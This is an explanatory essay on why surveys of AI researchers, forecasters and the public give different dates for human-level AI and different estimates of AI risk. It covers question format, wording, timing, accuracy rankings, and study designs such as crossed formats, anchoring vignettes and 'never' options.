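People often compare the researchers' date of 2047 with forecasts from three other sources. Metaculus is a website that combines the forecasts of anyone who signs up. Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records in competitions. The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress. Its newest dates are in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

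| Group | Date | Event and conditions | Form of the answer | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2047 | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, if science continues undisrupted | Three dates or three probabilities, pooled | October 2023 |
| Metaculus | 2039 | Someone announces a single system that passes a set of tests, including a long conversation with suspicious judges and the assembly of a model car | A curve over future dates | 2023 |
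| Metaculus | 2031 | The same | The same | 2025 |
| Samotsvety | 2043 | A system can pass for a highly capable person when judges try to expose it | Members' own forecasts, pooled | Early 2023 |
| AI Futures Project | 2027 | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the world's best human ones, if nobody deliberately slows development much | The group's judgment, informed by several models | November 2026 |

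In 2023, Metaculus users' date for human-level AI was eight years earlier than researchers' pooled date of 2047. This is poor evidence that Metaculus users expected human-level AI sooner, because the researchers' answers differed by about 17 years depending on the question format. Researchers given fixed probabilities put the date at about 2040, within a year or so of the Metaculus date, while those given fixed years put it at about 2057. Samotsvety's date of 2043 is four years before the researchers' pooled date but three years after the fixed-probabilities date.

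Neither half of the researchers answered in quite the same format as Metaculus users, who shape a whole probability curve on a screen and see dates and probabilities together, usually alongside the crowd's current forecast. Nobody has randomly assigned AI researchers to that format, so how it would affect their answers is unknown.

The events differ too. HLMI is much broader than passing a few tests and has a cost condition, which should make its date later. But HLMI only has to be feasible, whereas the Metaculus question requires someone to build the system and announce it, which should make the Metaculus date later. We don't know which effect is larger. *AGI* (artificial general intelligence) is the usual label for all these events, and *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of public forecasts, describes the term as less and less useful.

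### The month of the question

The Metaculus date moved eight years closer between 2023 and 2025. Comparing the researchers' 2047 with the 2025 Metaculus date of 2031 therefore sets people who answered in October 2023 against people who had seen about two more years of progress. Researchers' dates also move quickly, with a 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The results of the 2024 survey are now out in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which has "sooner than we thought" in its headline. That survey would be a fairer comparison for the 2025 Metaculus date. Metaculus users could revise their forecasts at any time, so even a 2023 Metaculus date may predate the release of GPT-4 that March.

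A single announcement can shift forecasts. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey that asked what score AI would reach by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December 2024, while the survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24 percent. That was higher than the median forecast from people who had answered before the announcement, and people who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

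In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone at the AI Futures Project, gave a 50 percent chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, all the project's contributors expected one in 2027, mainly because a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Researchers surveyed in 2023 could not have taken that estimate into account.

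Lifland and colleagues' 2027 forecast and the researchers' 2047 forecast are also for different events. In the same survey, AI Impacts asked when machines could do an AI researcher's job, which is closer to what Lifland and colleagues forecast. The researchers' answer was later than their date for HLMI, so using this closer match widens the gap.

A fairer comparison uses the probabilities each group gave for the same date. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that is better than top experts at virtually all tasks arriving before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, depending on the forecaster. The researchers' pooled forecast for HLMI was 10 percent by 2027. Converted to odds, the forecasts from Lifland and colleagues are 5 to 17 times the researchers' forecast. AI Impacts has not measured a format effect that large on this question at such short range. But the three years between the forecasts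 could explain much of the gap, and so could the difference in definitions. Lifland and colleagues describe AI that could automate all white-collar work, while HLMI also includes manual work.

### Have AI researchers changed their minds?

The same problem affects trends, which often combine surveys by different teams. Zhang and colleagues counted 19 surveys of when human-level AI would arrive, the first from 1972. Most of the pooled forecasts fell between 2035 and 2050, but most of those made since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070. This makes it look as though experts became more cautious just as deep learning took off.

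Part of the shift may come from the format. Before 2016, surveys of AI experts had mostly used fixed probabilities. For example, the 2012–13 survey in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) put the median 50 percent date around 2040 to 2050. The 2016 survey pooled both formats to get 2061, and its fixed-probabilities dates were about 29 percent closer than those from the other format. If the pooled wait of 45 years lies midway between the two formats, the fixed-probabilities answer alone would have been about 2053. The format would then account for eight years of the 11-to-21-year gap between the two surveys.

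Different definitions may explain some of the remaining difference. Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, which is an easier target than HLMI. They also surveyed different people, including participants at a conference on artificial general intelligence, who were presumably more optimistic about it than the average machine-learning author. The apparent shift to later forecasts after 2016 could therefore have happened without any individual expert becoming more cautious.

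A trend can also look flat when opinions have changed. Zhang and colleagues describe their respondents' 2019 forecasts as consistent with those from 2016. When both surveys are analysed in the same way, the 50 percent date is 2058 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2019 survey, which were 42 and 41 years away. But the 2019 question set a lower bar, so if researchers' opinions had not changed, the wait should have shortened by more than the three years that had passed. Researchers may have become more cautious, or they may have paid little attention to the definition and given their date for "human-level AI" both times.

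Zhang and colleagues gave the original definition to the 49 people who had also answered in 2016, and the group's pooled date went from 2062 to 2076. This fits growing caution, but the group is small and the change was not significant. The gap between their 2076 and the new respondents' 2060 also doesn't show that people who had answered before were warier. The two groups had different definitions, and only the returning group was told to assume that science would continue undisrupted. In addition, 14 percent of the people who returned had studied in Asia, compared with 29 percent of those who did not return, and researchers educated there tend to give earlier dates.

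Forecasts of narrow milestones moved the other way, to earlier dates. The year by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of writing a *New York Times* bestseller fell from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues took such changes as a sign of growing optimism, and suggested that advances in language models might explain this one. The AI Impacts surveys ask when a milestone will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. The 2019 survey asked when it would be "achieved and made public", which can only happen later. That change in wording should have made the forecasts later, so the 25-year drop is more striking. However, the 2019 fixed-years questions also named nearer years, which probably made the forecasts earlier.

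AI Impacts regards much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable with its own surveys, which support a trend much better.

### A risk of 70 percent against 5 percent

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The organisers asked the audience before and after the talk how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report a median of 70 percent afterwards among the 89 people who answered both times. In 2023, AI researchers had given a median of 5 percent on the question the organisers adapted, and 10 percent on one of the other versions.

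The talk accounts for some of the difference. The audience's median was already 50 percent before it began, and that is the fairer figure to compare with the researchers'. The median's rise to 70 percent also exaggerates the talk's effect. People chose one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of the chosen range, so the median could only move in jumps. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer before and after the talk.

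The organisers had also added a sentence to the researchers' question, telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose someone puts the risk at r if development is unimpeded and at s if it is not, and gives unimpeded development a probability of u. Their overall risk is

ur + (1 − u)s

If r, the risk without outside intervention, is 50 percent, the overall risk can be 5 percent only if u, the chance of no intervention, is at most 10 percent. If u is exactly 10 percent, intervention would also have to reduce the risk to zero. For the overall risk to match the researchers' other median, 10 percent, u would have to be 20 percent or less. People who attend a talk on this subject may be pessimistic about regulation, and few of them are likely to think both that intervention is nearly certain and that it would remove the danger. So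 the added sentence probably raised the answers but could not have multiplied them by ten.

The ranges also matter. A researcher who typed 5 percent would have had to choose "5–20%" at Harvard, and the analysis would have counted that answer as 12.5 percent. The seven midpoints average exactly 50, so a crowd choosing ranges at random would have produced nearly the same average as the audience did before the talk. Almost half the audience had already heard a great deal about the arguments, so this doesn't mean that people chose at random. But anyone unsure what to answer was likely to raise the average, because the middle of the list was 40 to 60 percent. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody tested it by giving half the audience the researchers' blank box.

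Answers to another question show that the people surveyed were different. Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, using the same wording as earlier surveys. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience agreed, compared with 70 percent of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Wording can't explain these gaps. Changes in opinion between surveys might explain part of them, but a difference of more than 50 points between two samples at one university mostly reflects who chose to attend the talk, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates.

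### Risks described in words

Polls of the public often ask for answers in words instead of numbers. About two thirds of Americans in a September 2026 poll saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). That figure is a share of people, so it can't be compared directly with the researchers' 5 percent, which is a probability.

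The researchers' answers can also be expressed as a share of people. Grace and colleagues found that 38 to 51 percent of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. If members of the public call a risk "moderate" from 10 percent upwards, the two groups differ by 15 to 30 points. If they use the word from 5 percent upwards, at least half of the researchers would count as seeing a moderate risk or worse, and the gap would be smaller. The Harvard survey labelled 5 to 20 percent "unlikely", so a person could reasonably describe the same probability as unlikely or as a moderate risk.

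### Fewer jobs or mass unemployment

Polls about AI and jobs ask about very different outcomes. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 64 percent of US adults and 39 percent of AI experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that August, 71 percent of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently.

Read as forecasts, the two polls imply that more Americans expect permanent mass job losses than expect any fall in the number of jobs, which is inconsistent. This is probably because the second poll asked about concern, and someone who gives permanent job losses a 10 percent chance can be very concerned about them without expecting them. Comparing Pew's experts with the Reuters/Ipsos public instead of the Pew public would also widen the gap between experts and the public from 25 points to 32, even if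 public opinion had not changed.

Even when every poll asks for a forecast, wording can change the result substantially. If 30 people in a group of 100 expect no fall in employment, 45 a small fall, 15 a large fall and 10 a collapse, then 70 will agree that AI will mean fewer jobs, but perhaps only 10 will agree that it will cause mass unemployment. Two pollsters who put these different questions to two groups with identical beliefs would find a gap of about 60 points.

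The AI Impacts question about automating every occupation is different again, because researchers are supposed to ignore adoption when answering it. Neither the HLMI date nor the later FAOL date is a forecast of unemployment, because a researcher could expect mass unemployment decades before machines can do every job, or expect people to keep working even after machines can do them all.

### Who has been most accurate

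As forecasts come due, writers have begun to rank the groups by accuracy. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd judged that a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

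The forecasts behind this ranking came in several forms:

| Forecast | Form of the answer | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's own, for FrontierMath | A score at a set date | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters, for the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | An amount at a set date | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
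| AI researchers, for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics | Dates and probabilities, pooled | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, for the yearly revenue of the largest AI company | An amount in a story | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI company leaders | Public statements | "Six months" | Six to 18 months |

The best evidence in the ranking comes from the monthly panel that Murphy and colleagues run. Its three groups forecast the same benchmark scores for the same dates, so an easier format for one group cannot explain the experts' lead. Todd, who took part in that panel, predicted faster progress than most participants but still underestimated it.

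The company leaders are much harder to rank. They choose what to predict and when, they seldom give a probability, and people mostly remember the bold statements. Todd also made an allowance for them but not for the others, accepting a forecast of six months for an event that took 18, three times as long. If the allowance worked in both directions, a forecast of three years for something that took one would count as equally good. Some of the other forecasts would fail even then. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to reach 97 percent on FrontierMath in 2030, and it reached 94 percent about a year later, roughly a fifth of the time Todd had predicted.

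Another difference is that *AI 2027* describes the course of events its authors considered most likely, while surveys usually report a median. If someone thinks a technology will probably come soon but might take decades, their most likely year is earlier than their median year. They will therefore seem to expect the technology sooner if asked for a scenario than if asked for a median. Todd notes this difference and considers the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described.

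### How fast progress rewards early dates

When nearly every forecast date turns out to be too late, any format that elicits earlier dates makes the people using it look more accurate. Suppose two panels have identical opinions about three milestones. The first answers in the fixed-probabilities format and the second in the fixed-years format, which we assume makes the forecast time to each milestone 50 percent longer. The table gives the number of years until each milestone.

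| | Milestone A | Milestone B | Milestone C | First panel's average error | Second panel's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First panel's forecast | 4 | 8 | 12 | | |
| Second panel's forecast | 6 | 12 | 18 | | |
| Outcome if progress is fast | 3 | 6 | 9 | 2 years | 6 years |
| Outcome if progress is slow | 7 | 14 | 21 | 6 years | 2 years |

If progress is fast, the first panel seems three times as accurate as the second, and if it is slow, the ranking is exactly reversed. Each panel knows the same things in both cases. A group that knew nothing about AI but named early dates for everything would also have done well over the past 18 months.

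Some forecasting errors are too large for question format to explain. The researchers' forecast of about 2054 for a major mathematical problem combines answers from both formats. If fixed probabilities bring the date closer by as much as they did for HLMI, researchers asked only in that format would have said the mid-2040s, which is still nearly two decades late. The conclusion that researchers underestimated AI's progress in mathematics therefore holds in either format, but a change of format might alter the ranking of two groups whose errors are close together.

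Scoring date forecasts before they have all come due also favours early dates. If a milestone arrives before its forecast date, the error is visible immediately, but a forecast of 2030 cannot be shown to be too early until 2030 has passed. An analyst who scores forecasts in 2026 will therefore find many that were too late and few that were too early, whatever the final proportions turn out to be. Questions that ask for a score or an amount on a set date avoid this problem because all the answers can be checked at the same time.

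Earlier assessments reached different results. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 researcher survey the year after ChatGPT appeared and found the broad picture "just right", neither too fast nor too slow. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published an analysis of a Metaculus tournament in which forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and several other measures. Todd's comparison contains a similar split, since most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment. Optimists will therefore look good in a ranking made up mostly of benchmark questions and bad in one made up mostly of economic questions.

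Comparisons also depend on which forecasters take part. In the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the monthly panel, had expected only 32 percent a year later than that. Both groups forecast a score on a set date. Epoch AI's forecasters were less accurate on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

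Superforecasters do not come last on everything, and they roughly matched the experts on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points to a question in the monthly panel's February 2026 results on which superforecasters expected AI to advance soonest. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in how they compare with other groups, but readers can easily check the order of the groups on that question against the panel's published results.

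## Study designs that separate format from judgment

Researchers who plan their own comparison, unlike those who compare published forecasts, can choose the questions. A few fairly easy choices remove much of the ambiguity about whether a difference comes from format or judgment. Finding out whether a format affects one group more than another takes far more work.

### Crossing groups with formats

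The basic design, used in the laundry-robot example, randomly assigns the members of each group to a format. It prevents gaps that arise only because the groups answered in different formats. The study should report the gap within each format as well as the average gap, which may differ from both. If a gap remains, its cause is still unknown, because engineers and historians differ in age, income and effort as well as in knowledge.

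Keeping each person on one format for the whole survey, as the AI Impacts surveys do, has a subtler weakness. If the fixed-probabilities half happens to include slightly more optimists, every question will show earlier dates in that format. A gap that appears in dozens of questions is therefore weaker evidence than the same gap in dozens of separate experiments, because the same two groups answered every question. Randomly reassigning formats for each topic would solve this, but it might confuse respondents.

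### The price of detecting an interaction

Suppose N people take part, half of them engineers and half historians, with half of each group in each format. Let σ be the standard deviation of the answers in each of the four cells, a measure of how widely they spread. The average format shift compares N/2 people with N/2 others, so its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

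The interaction is the engineers' shift minus the historians' shift. It depends on four averages, each from only N/4 people, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average shift. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction as large as the average shift takes four times the sample, and detecting an interaction half that size takes sixteen times. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, considers half a reasonable default, but the sixteenfold increase depends on that assumption. The table applies Gelman's three cases to format shifts in years, assuming that 300 people are enough to detect the average shift.

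| Engineers' shift | Historians' shift | Average shift | Interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 4,800 |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 1,200 |
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 300 |

A survey that has an 80 percent chance of detecting the average shift has only a 10 percent chance of detecting an interaction half as large. If the estimated interaction is statistically significant, it will on average be more than three times the true value. Gelman therefore advises researchers to accept the uncertainty and not to look for significance. They can publish the estimated interaction with its margin of error, so readers can see which sizes are consistent with the data.

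With about 1,400 people, the survey of machine experience could reliably have detected only a difference of about eleven percentage points or more between the groups in how much the format changed their estimated chance for 2100. This assumes that answers varied as much in both formats as they did with fixed years. The format moved the groups' averages by only eleven and fourteen points, so a difference that large would have meant that one group reacted about twice as strongly as the other, or that one barely reacted at all.

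Small groups make interactions harder to detect. The 2022 tournament had 89 superforecasters, so a crossed design would put about 45 in each format. Even with an unlimited number of experts for comparison, the study could reliably detect only interactions of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger.

Some researchers avoid the need for a larger sample by testing each group separately. If the engineers' shift is significant and the historians' is not, they conclude that the format affects engineers more. The blog Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons so many small studies seem to find interactions. By its calculation, if 100 people are enough to detect an effect in one setting, it takes 800 to show that the effect is 70 percent smaller in another.

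### Both formats from one person

Asking each person in both formats makes the estimate more precise. An optimist gives early dates in both, and the optimism cancels out when the researcher subtracts one answer from the other. If people's two answers correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the interaction halves, so a quarter as many people would give the same precision. The researcher also learns whether most people shift moderately or a few shift a lot, which the surveys of AI researchers could not show.

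The drawback is that respondents may copy their first answer when giving the second. Someone who has just said that a robot has an even chance of arriving within 20 years may remember this when asked for the probability that it arrives within 20 years, and type 50 to save effort or avoid looking inconsistent. Copying makes the format shift look smaller. It also makes each person's two answers more alike, so the misleading result will look precise.

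The researcher can make copying harder by putting other topics between the two questions and naming years that the person has not mentioned. To measure copying, the researcher can randomize which format each person sees first, so that the first answers alone form an ordinary crossed experiment. If those answers show a gap of seventeen years between the formats, but each person's own two answers differ by only five years on average, copying has probably hidden most of the shift.

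At the end, the researcher can plot both sets of answers on one chart and ask people to resolve any conflicts. If the engineers and historians then agree, much of the original gap probably came from the format. Continued disagreement would make the format a less likely explanation. But the revised answers may not be more accurate, since people may choose a midpoint between their conflicting answers, and a consistent forecast can still be badly wrong.

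Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend such checks for extreme risks, where nobody can yet score accuracy. They want forecasters to practise spotting when they give a set of outcomes a lower probability than its parts, such as a war in the next three years compared with a war in each of those years.

### Drawing the whole curve

Adamczewski points out that respondents to the AI Impacts surveys typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curve that analysts later fitted to their answers. With a graphical tool, people draw their own cumulative curve on a chart of dates and probabilities. The tool can reject a curve that falls over time, which prevents contradictory answers, and the researcher does not have to guess the probabilities between points.

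A graphical tool is also a format and has its own effects. If it opens with a ready-made curve, people may adjust too little from it. A date axis that ends in 2100 also suggests a different time scale from one that ends in 2500. Researchers can vary both features at random to see how much they matter.

Tools also differ in the distribution shapes they allow. In *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions*, a representative US sample gave the lowest and highest inflation they expected, then used two sliders to set the average and spread of their forecast. The sliders restrict people to one family of curves, although people can see the result. In a *distribution builder*, people place markers in columns and can make almost any shape. Hu (2020) compared a builder with sliders in several studies and recommended the builder, other things being equal. But the builder divides outcomes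 into bins, and in experiments by Hu and Simmons, dividing outcomes into bins usually made people more confident.

Groups may also react differently to a graphical tool, because some people read charts every day and others rarely do. The tool therefore works best as an additional format in a crossed design, not as a replacement for the design.

### A way to answer "never"

A survey without a "never" option can create an interaction between groups that agree about timing. Let n be a group's probability that the event never happens, and let G(t) be the chance that it happens within t years if it happens at all. The group's cumulative forecast curve is then

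F(t) = (1 − n) × G(t)

Suppose two groups agree that if the laundry robot ever arrives, there is a 50 percent chance it arrives within 20 years and a 90 percent chance it arrives within 50. The first group gives "never" 10 percent, and the second gives it 40 percent. In the fixed-years format, the first group should answer 45 percent for 20 years and 81 percent for 50 years, and the second should answer 30 and 54 percent. In the fixed-probabilities format, the second group has no 90 percent date. If both groups ignore the chance of "never" and type dates anyway, both will answer 20 years for 50 percent and 50 years for 90 percent, and they will appear to agree completely.

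Researchers can ask everyone for the chance of "never" before asking about dates, and report disagreement about whether the event will happen separately from disagreement about when. Every format must allow "never" as an answer, for example through a button beside the date box or a drawn curve that levels off below 100 percent. If only one format shows this option, people using that format may give it more probability simply because they see it. The question should also define "never", for instance by stating whether it includes a future in which civilisation collapses first.

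### The same questions in the same order

Researchers should give both groups the same definitions, conditions and time horizons, word for word. Even then, "within 20 years" refers to a different calendar year for each group if one answers a year after the other. Naming a calendar year gives them the same date to forecast, but the later group will still have seen another year of news. Surveying both groups in the same weeks avoids both problems.

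Dreksler and colleagues randomised the order of their four main blocks of questions and asked AI researchers their additional questions only after those blocks. AI researchers and the public were therefore equally likely to reach the forecasts after thinking about the moral status of machines. Random order gives both groups the same mix of earlier questions on average, but those questions could still influence one group more than the other.

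### Whether two groups use a scale in the same way

Even identical questions can produce a false gap if the groups use the answer scale differently. A scale has *measurement invariance* when people with the same belief give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. In a simple model,

answer = a + b × belief

The scale is invariant if a and b are the same in both groups. If a is higher in one group, its members give higher numbers at every level of belief. If b is higher, their answers are further apart for the same difference in belief.

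If a study asks only one question, the researcher cannot tell whether one group answers higher out of habit or because it holds a stronger belief. With several questions about the same belief, the researcher can check whether the answers follow the same pattern in both groups, usually with factor analysis. But a habit that raises all of one group's answers by the same amount leaves the pattern unchanged, so the researcher would mistake it for a stronger belief.

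*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) uses *anchoring vignettes* to correct for differences in how people use a rating scale. Respondents rate short descriptions of invented people on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Since everyone rates the same descriptions, differences in those ratings reflect how respondents use the scale.

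King and colleagues asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them, on a scale from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted a ruling party out of office. Respondents also rated how much say five invented people had in getting the government to address their lack of clean drinking water. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of one of these people, Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence. When King and colleagues compared each person's answer with that person's ratings of the five cases, the Mexicans ranked above the Chinese.

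The same reversal could happen with forecasts. Suppose an expert gives an AI catastrophe a 5 percent chance and a described danger a 10 percent chance, while a superforecaster gives the AI catastrophe 1 percent and the same described danger 0.5 percent. The expert's number for AI is higher, but only the superforecaster rates AI as more dangerous than the described case.

The correction depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that each person uses the scale the same way for the described cases as for the question of interest. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands each case the same way, apart from random error. Vignette equivalence is hard to achieve for forecasts because judging a described danger takes some of the same skills as judging AI. An engineer and a historian might rate an invented reactor differently because the engineer knows more about reactors,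 and the correction would then remove a real difference in judgment.

Vignettes work better with answers in words than with numerical answers, because the description can include the probability. A pollster could tell everyone that a dam has a 5 percent chance of failing this century and ask whether the risk is low, moderate or high. If most of the public but few AI researchers call it moderate, the two groups use the word differently, and the pollster can adjust for this when comparing their answers about AI. Response consistency remains a concern, since people might call 5 percent moderate for a dam and high for human extinction.

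King and colleagues also asked people to choose the described case closest to their own situation. This worked less well, partly because people found it hard to keep all the cases in mind. The monthly panel's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress is similar, because panelists have to compare three long scenarios. *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* describes methods for choosing the most informative vignettes.

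### Questions with known answers

Researchers can also check answers against outside facts. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, mentions checking people's claims to have voted against public records and their ratings of their own health against medical tests. Similarly, researchers can check forecasters' answers against the recorded frequencies of risks and the outcomes of near-term events.

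A researcher could ask superforecasters and members of the public to estimate the risk of dying from each of twenty rare causes, with half of each group answering in percentages and half in odds. The researcher could then compare the estimates with recorded death rates to see how far off each group is in each format. If the public's percentages are a hundred times too high and its odds are about right, the researcher has a reason to distrust the public's percentages for other very small risks. Some people may know or look up the figures, so the list should include obscure causes.

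Questions about early signs of a long-run outcome can be resolved soon enough to show which format gave each group the more accurate answers. Karger and colleagues describe signs that experts named in 2015 for a scenario in which AI causes major upheaval in white-collar work by 2040. The experts looked for signs that would correlate with the outcome but not with one another.

Any such correction is unlikely to carry over to forecasts of full automation or human extinction, which have no past cases to recall. Karger and colleagues planned to let forecasters practise in simulated worlds, including on probabilities below 1 percent, but acknowledged that researchers have struggled to make training carry over even between subjects that differ only superficially.

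Questions with known answers are more useful for ruling out a format than for calculating a correction. If a group cannot express a known risk of 1 in 300,000 as a percentage, its percentage estimates of extinction risk probably don't express its views well either. If it can, that is only weak evidence that its extinction estimates do.

### Repairing comparisons already published

If a study published its answers separately by format, an analyst can reweight them. Suppose the engineers in two samples both forecast an average of 20 years when given fixed probabilities and 36 years when given fixed years. If three quarters of one sample answered with fixed probabilities, its overall average is 24 years. If half of the other sample did, its average is 28. The four-year gap disappears once the analyst gives the formats equal weight in both samples.

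If two studies use different formats, an analyst can convert both sets of answers to points on a cumulative curve and compare them at the same date. Suppose one group gives 30 percent at 20 years and 50 percent at 40, and another gives 50 percent at 30 years. Because a cumulative curve never falls, the first group's probability at 30 years must be between 30 and 50 percent. The groups' probabilities at that date differ by at most 20 points, and may not differ at all. This conversion puts the answers in the same form but does not remove the format's influence on them.

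The analyst also has to use the same method to combine the forecasts in each group. Adamczewski gives the example of two people who answer 0.1 and 10 percent. The average of their probabilities is about 5 percent, but the geometric mean of their odds (the square root of the product of the two odds) corresponds to about 1 percent. Two analysts could start from the same answers and publish figures that differ by a factor of about five. The method matters most for groups whose members give very small probabilities, as some superforecasters do.

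Another option is to check whether the largest format effect seen elsewhere could explain the gap. The table shows the largest shifts measured for three ways that questions can differ.

| Difference between the questions | Largest measured shift | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years instead of fixed probabilities | Waits 2 times as long | AI researchers, 2023 |
| All occupations instead of all tasks | Waits 3.9 times as long | AI researchers, 2023 |
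| Odds with examples instead of percentages | Probabilities 750,000 times lower | College graduates, 2022 |

If one group's median forecast of the wait until an event is R times another's, and the difference between their questions could change that ratio by a factor of at most k, then the ratio for identical questions lies between R/k and R × k. If the published ratio is 3 and k is 2, the ratio for identical questions lies between 1.5 and 6, so the same group would still expect the event sooner. If the published ratio is 1.5 and k is still 2, the range is 0.75 to 3, and either group might expect the event sooner.

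This calculation is only as reliable as the value of k. The largest measured shift may not be the largest possible, and the public's answers may shift more than those of AI researchers. For odds, the range is so wide that it covers almost any gap between groups. AI Impacts doubts that this effect is typical, because it knows of only one time researchers have seen it. It also argues that if thinking about rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, the AI researchers who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines should give lower risks than the others, but they give similar or somewhat higher ones.

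Analysts can often avoid these approximations for AI researchers, because the 2023 answers and Adamczewski's code are public. If another study asked a group to forecast the automation of all tasks in the fixed-probabilities format, an analyst can select the 875 researchers who answered the same question in that format and pool their answers as that study did. A test of whether format affects researchers educated in Asia and North America differently could reliably detect a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between the two format effects.

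### Six questions about a claimed group difference

A reader who sees a headline such as "Experts expect AI sooner than the public" can ask:

1. Did both groups answer in the same format, with the same dates or options to choose from and the same chance to say "never"?
2. Did they forecast the same event, under the same conditions, after the same earlier questions and at about the same time?
3. If the study used several formats, did chance decide who got which, and is the gap similar in each?
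4. Could a format or wording effect as large as those measured elsewhere produce the whole gap?
5. Do the groups stay in the same order at other dates and probabilities, and does the gap still look large in another unit, such as a ratio instead of years?
6. Did the researchers check, with a shared case or a question with a known answer, that both groups use the scale in the same way?
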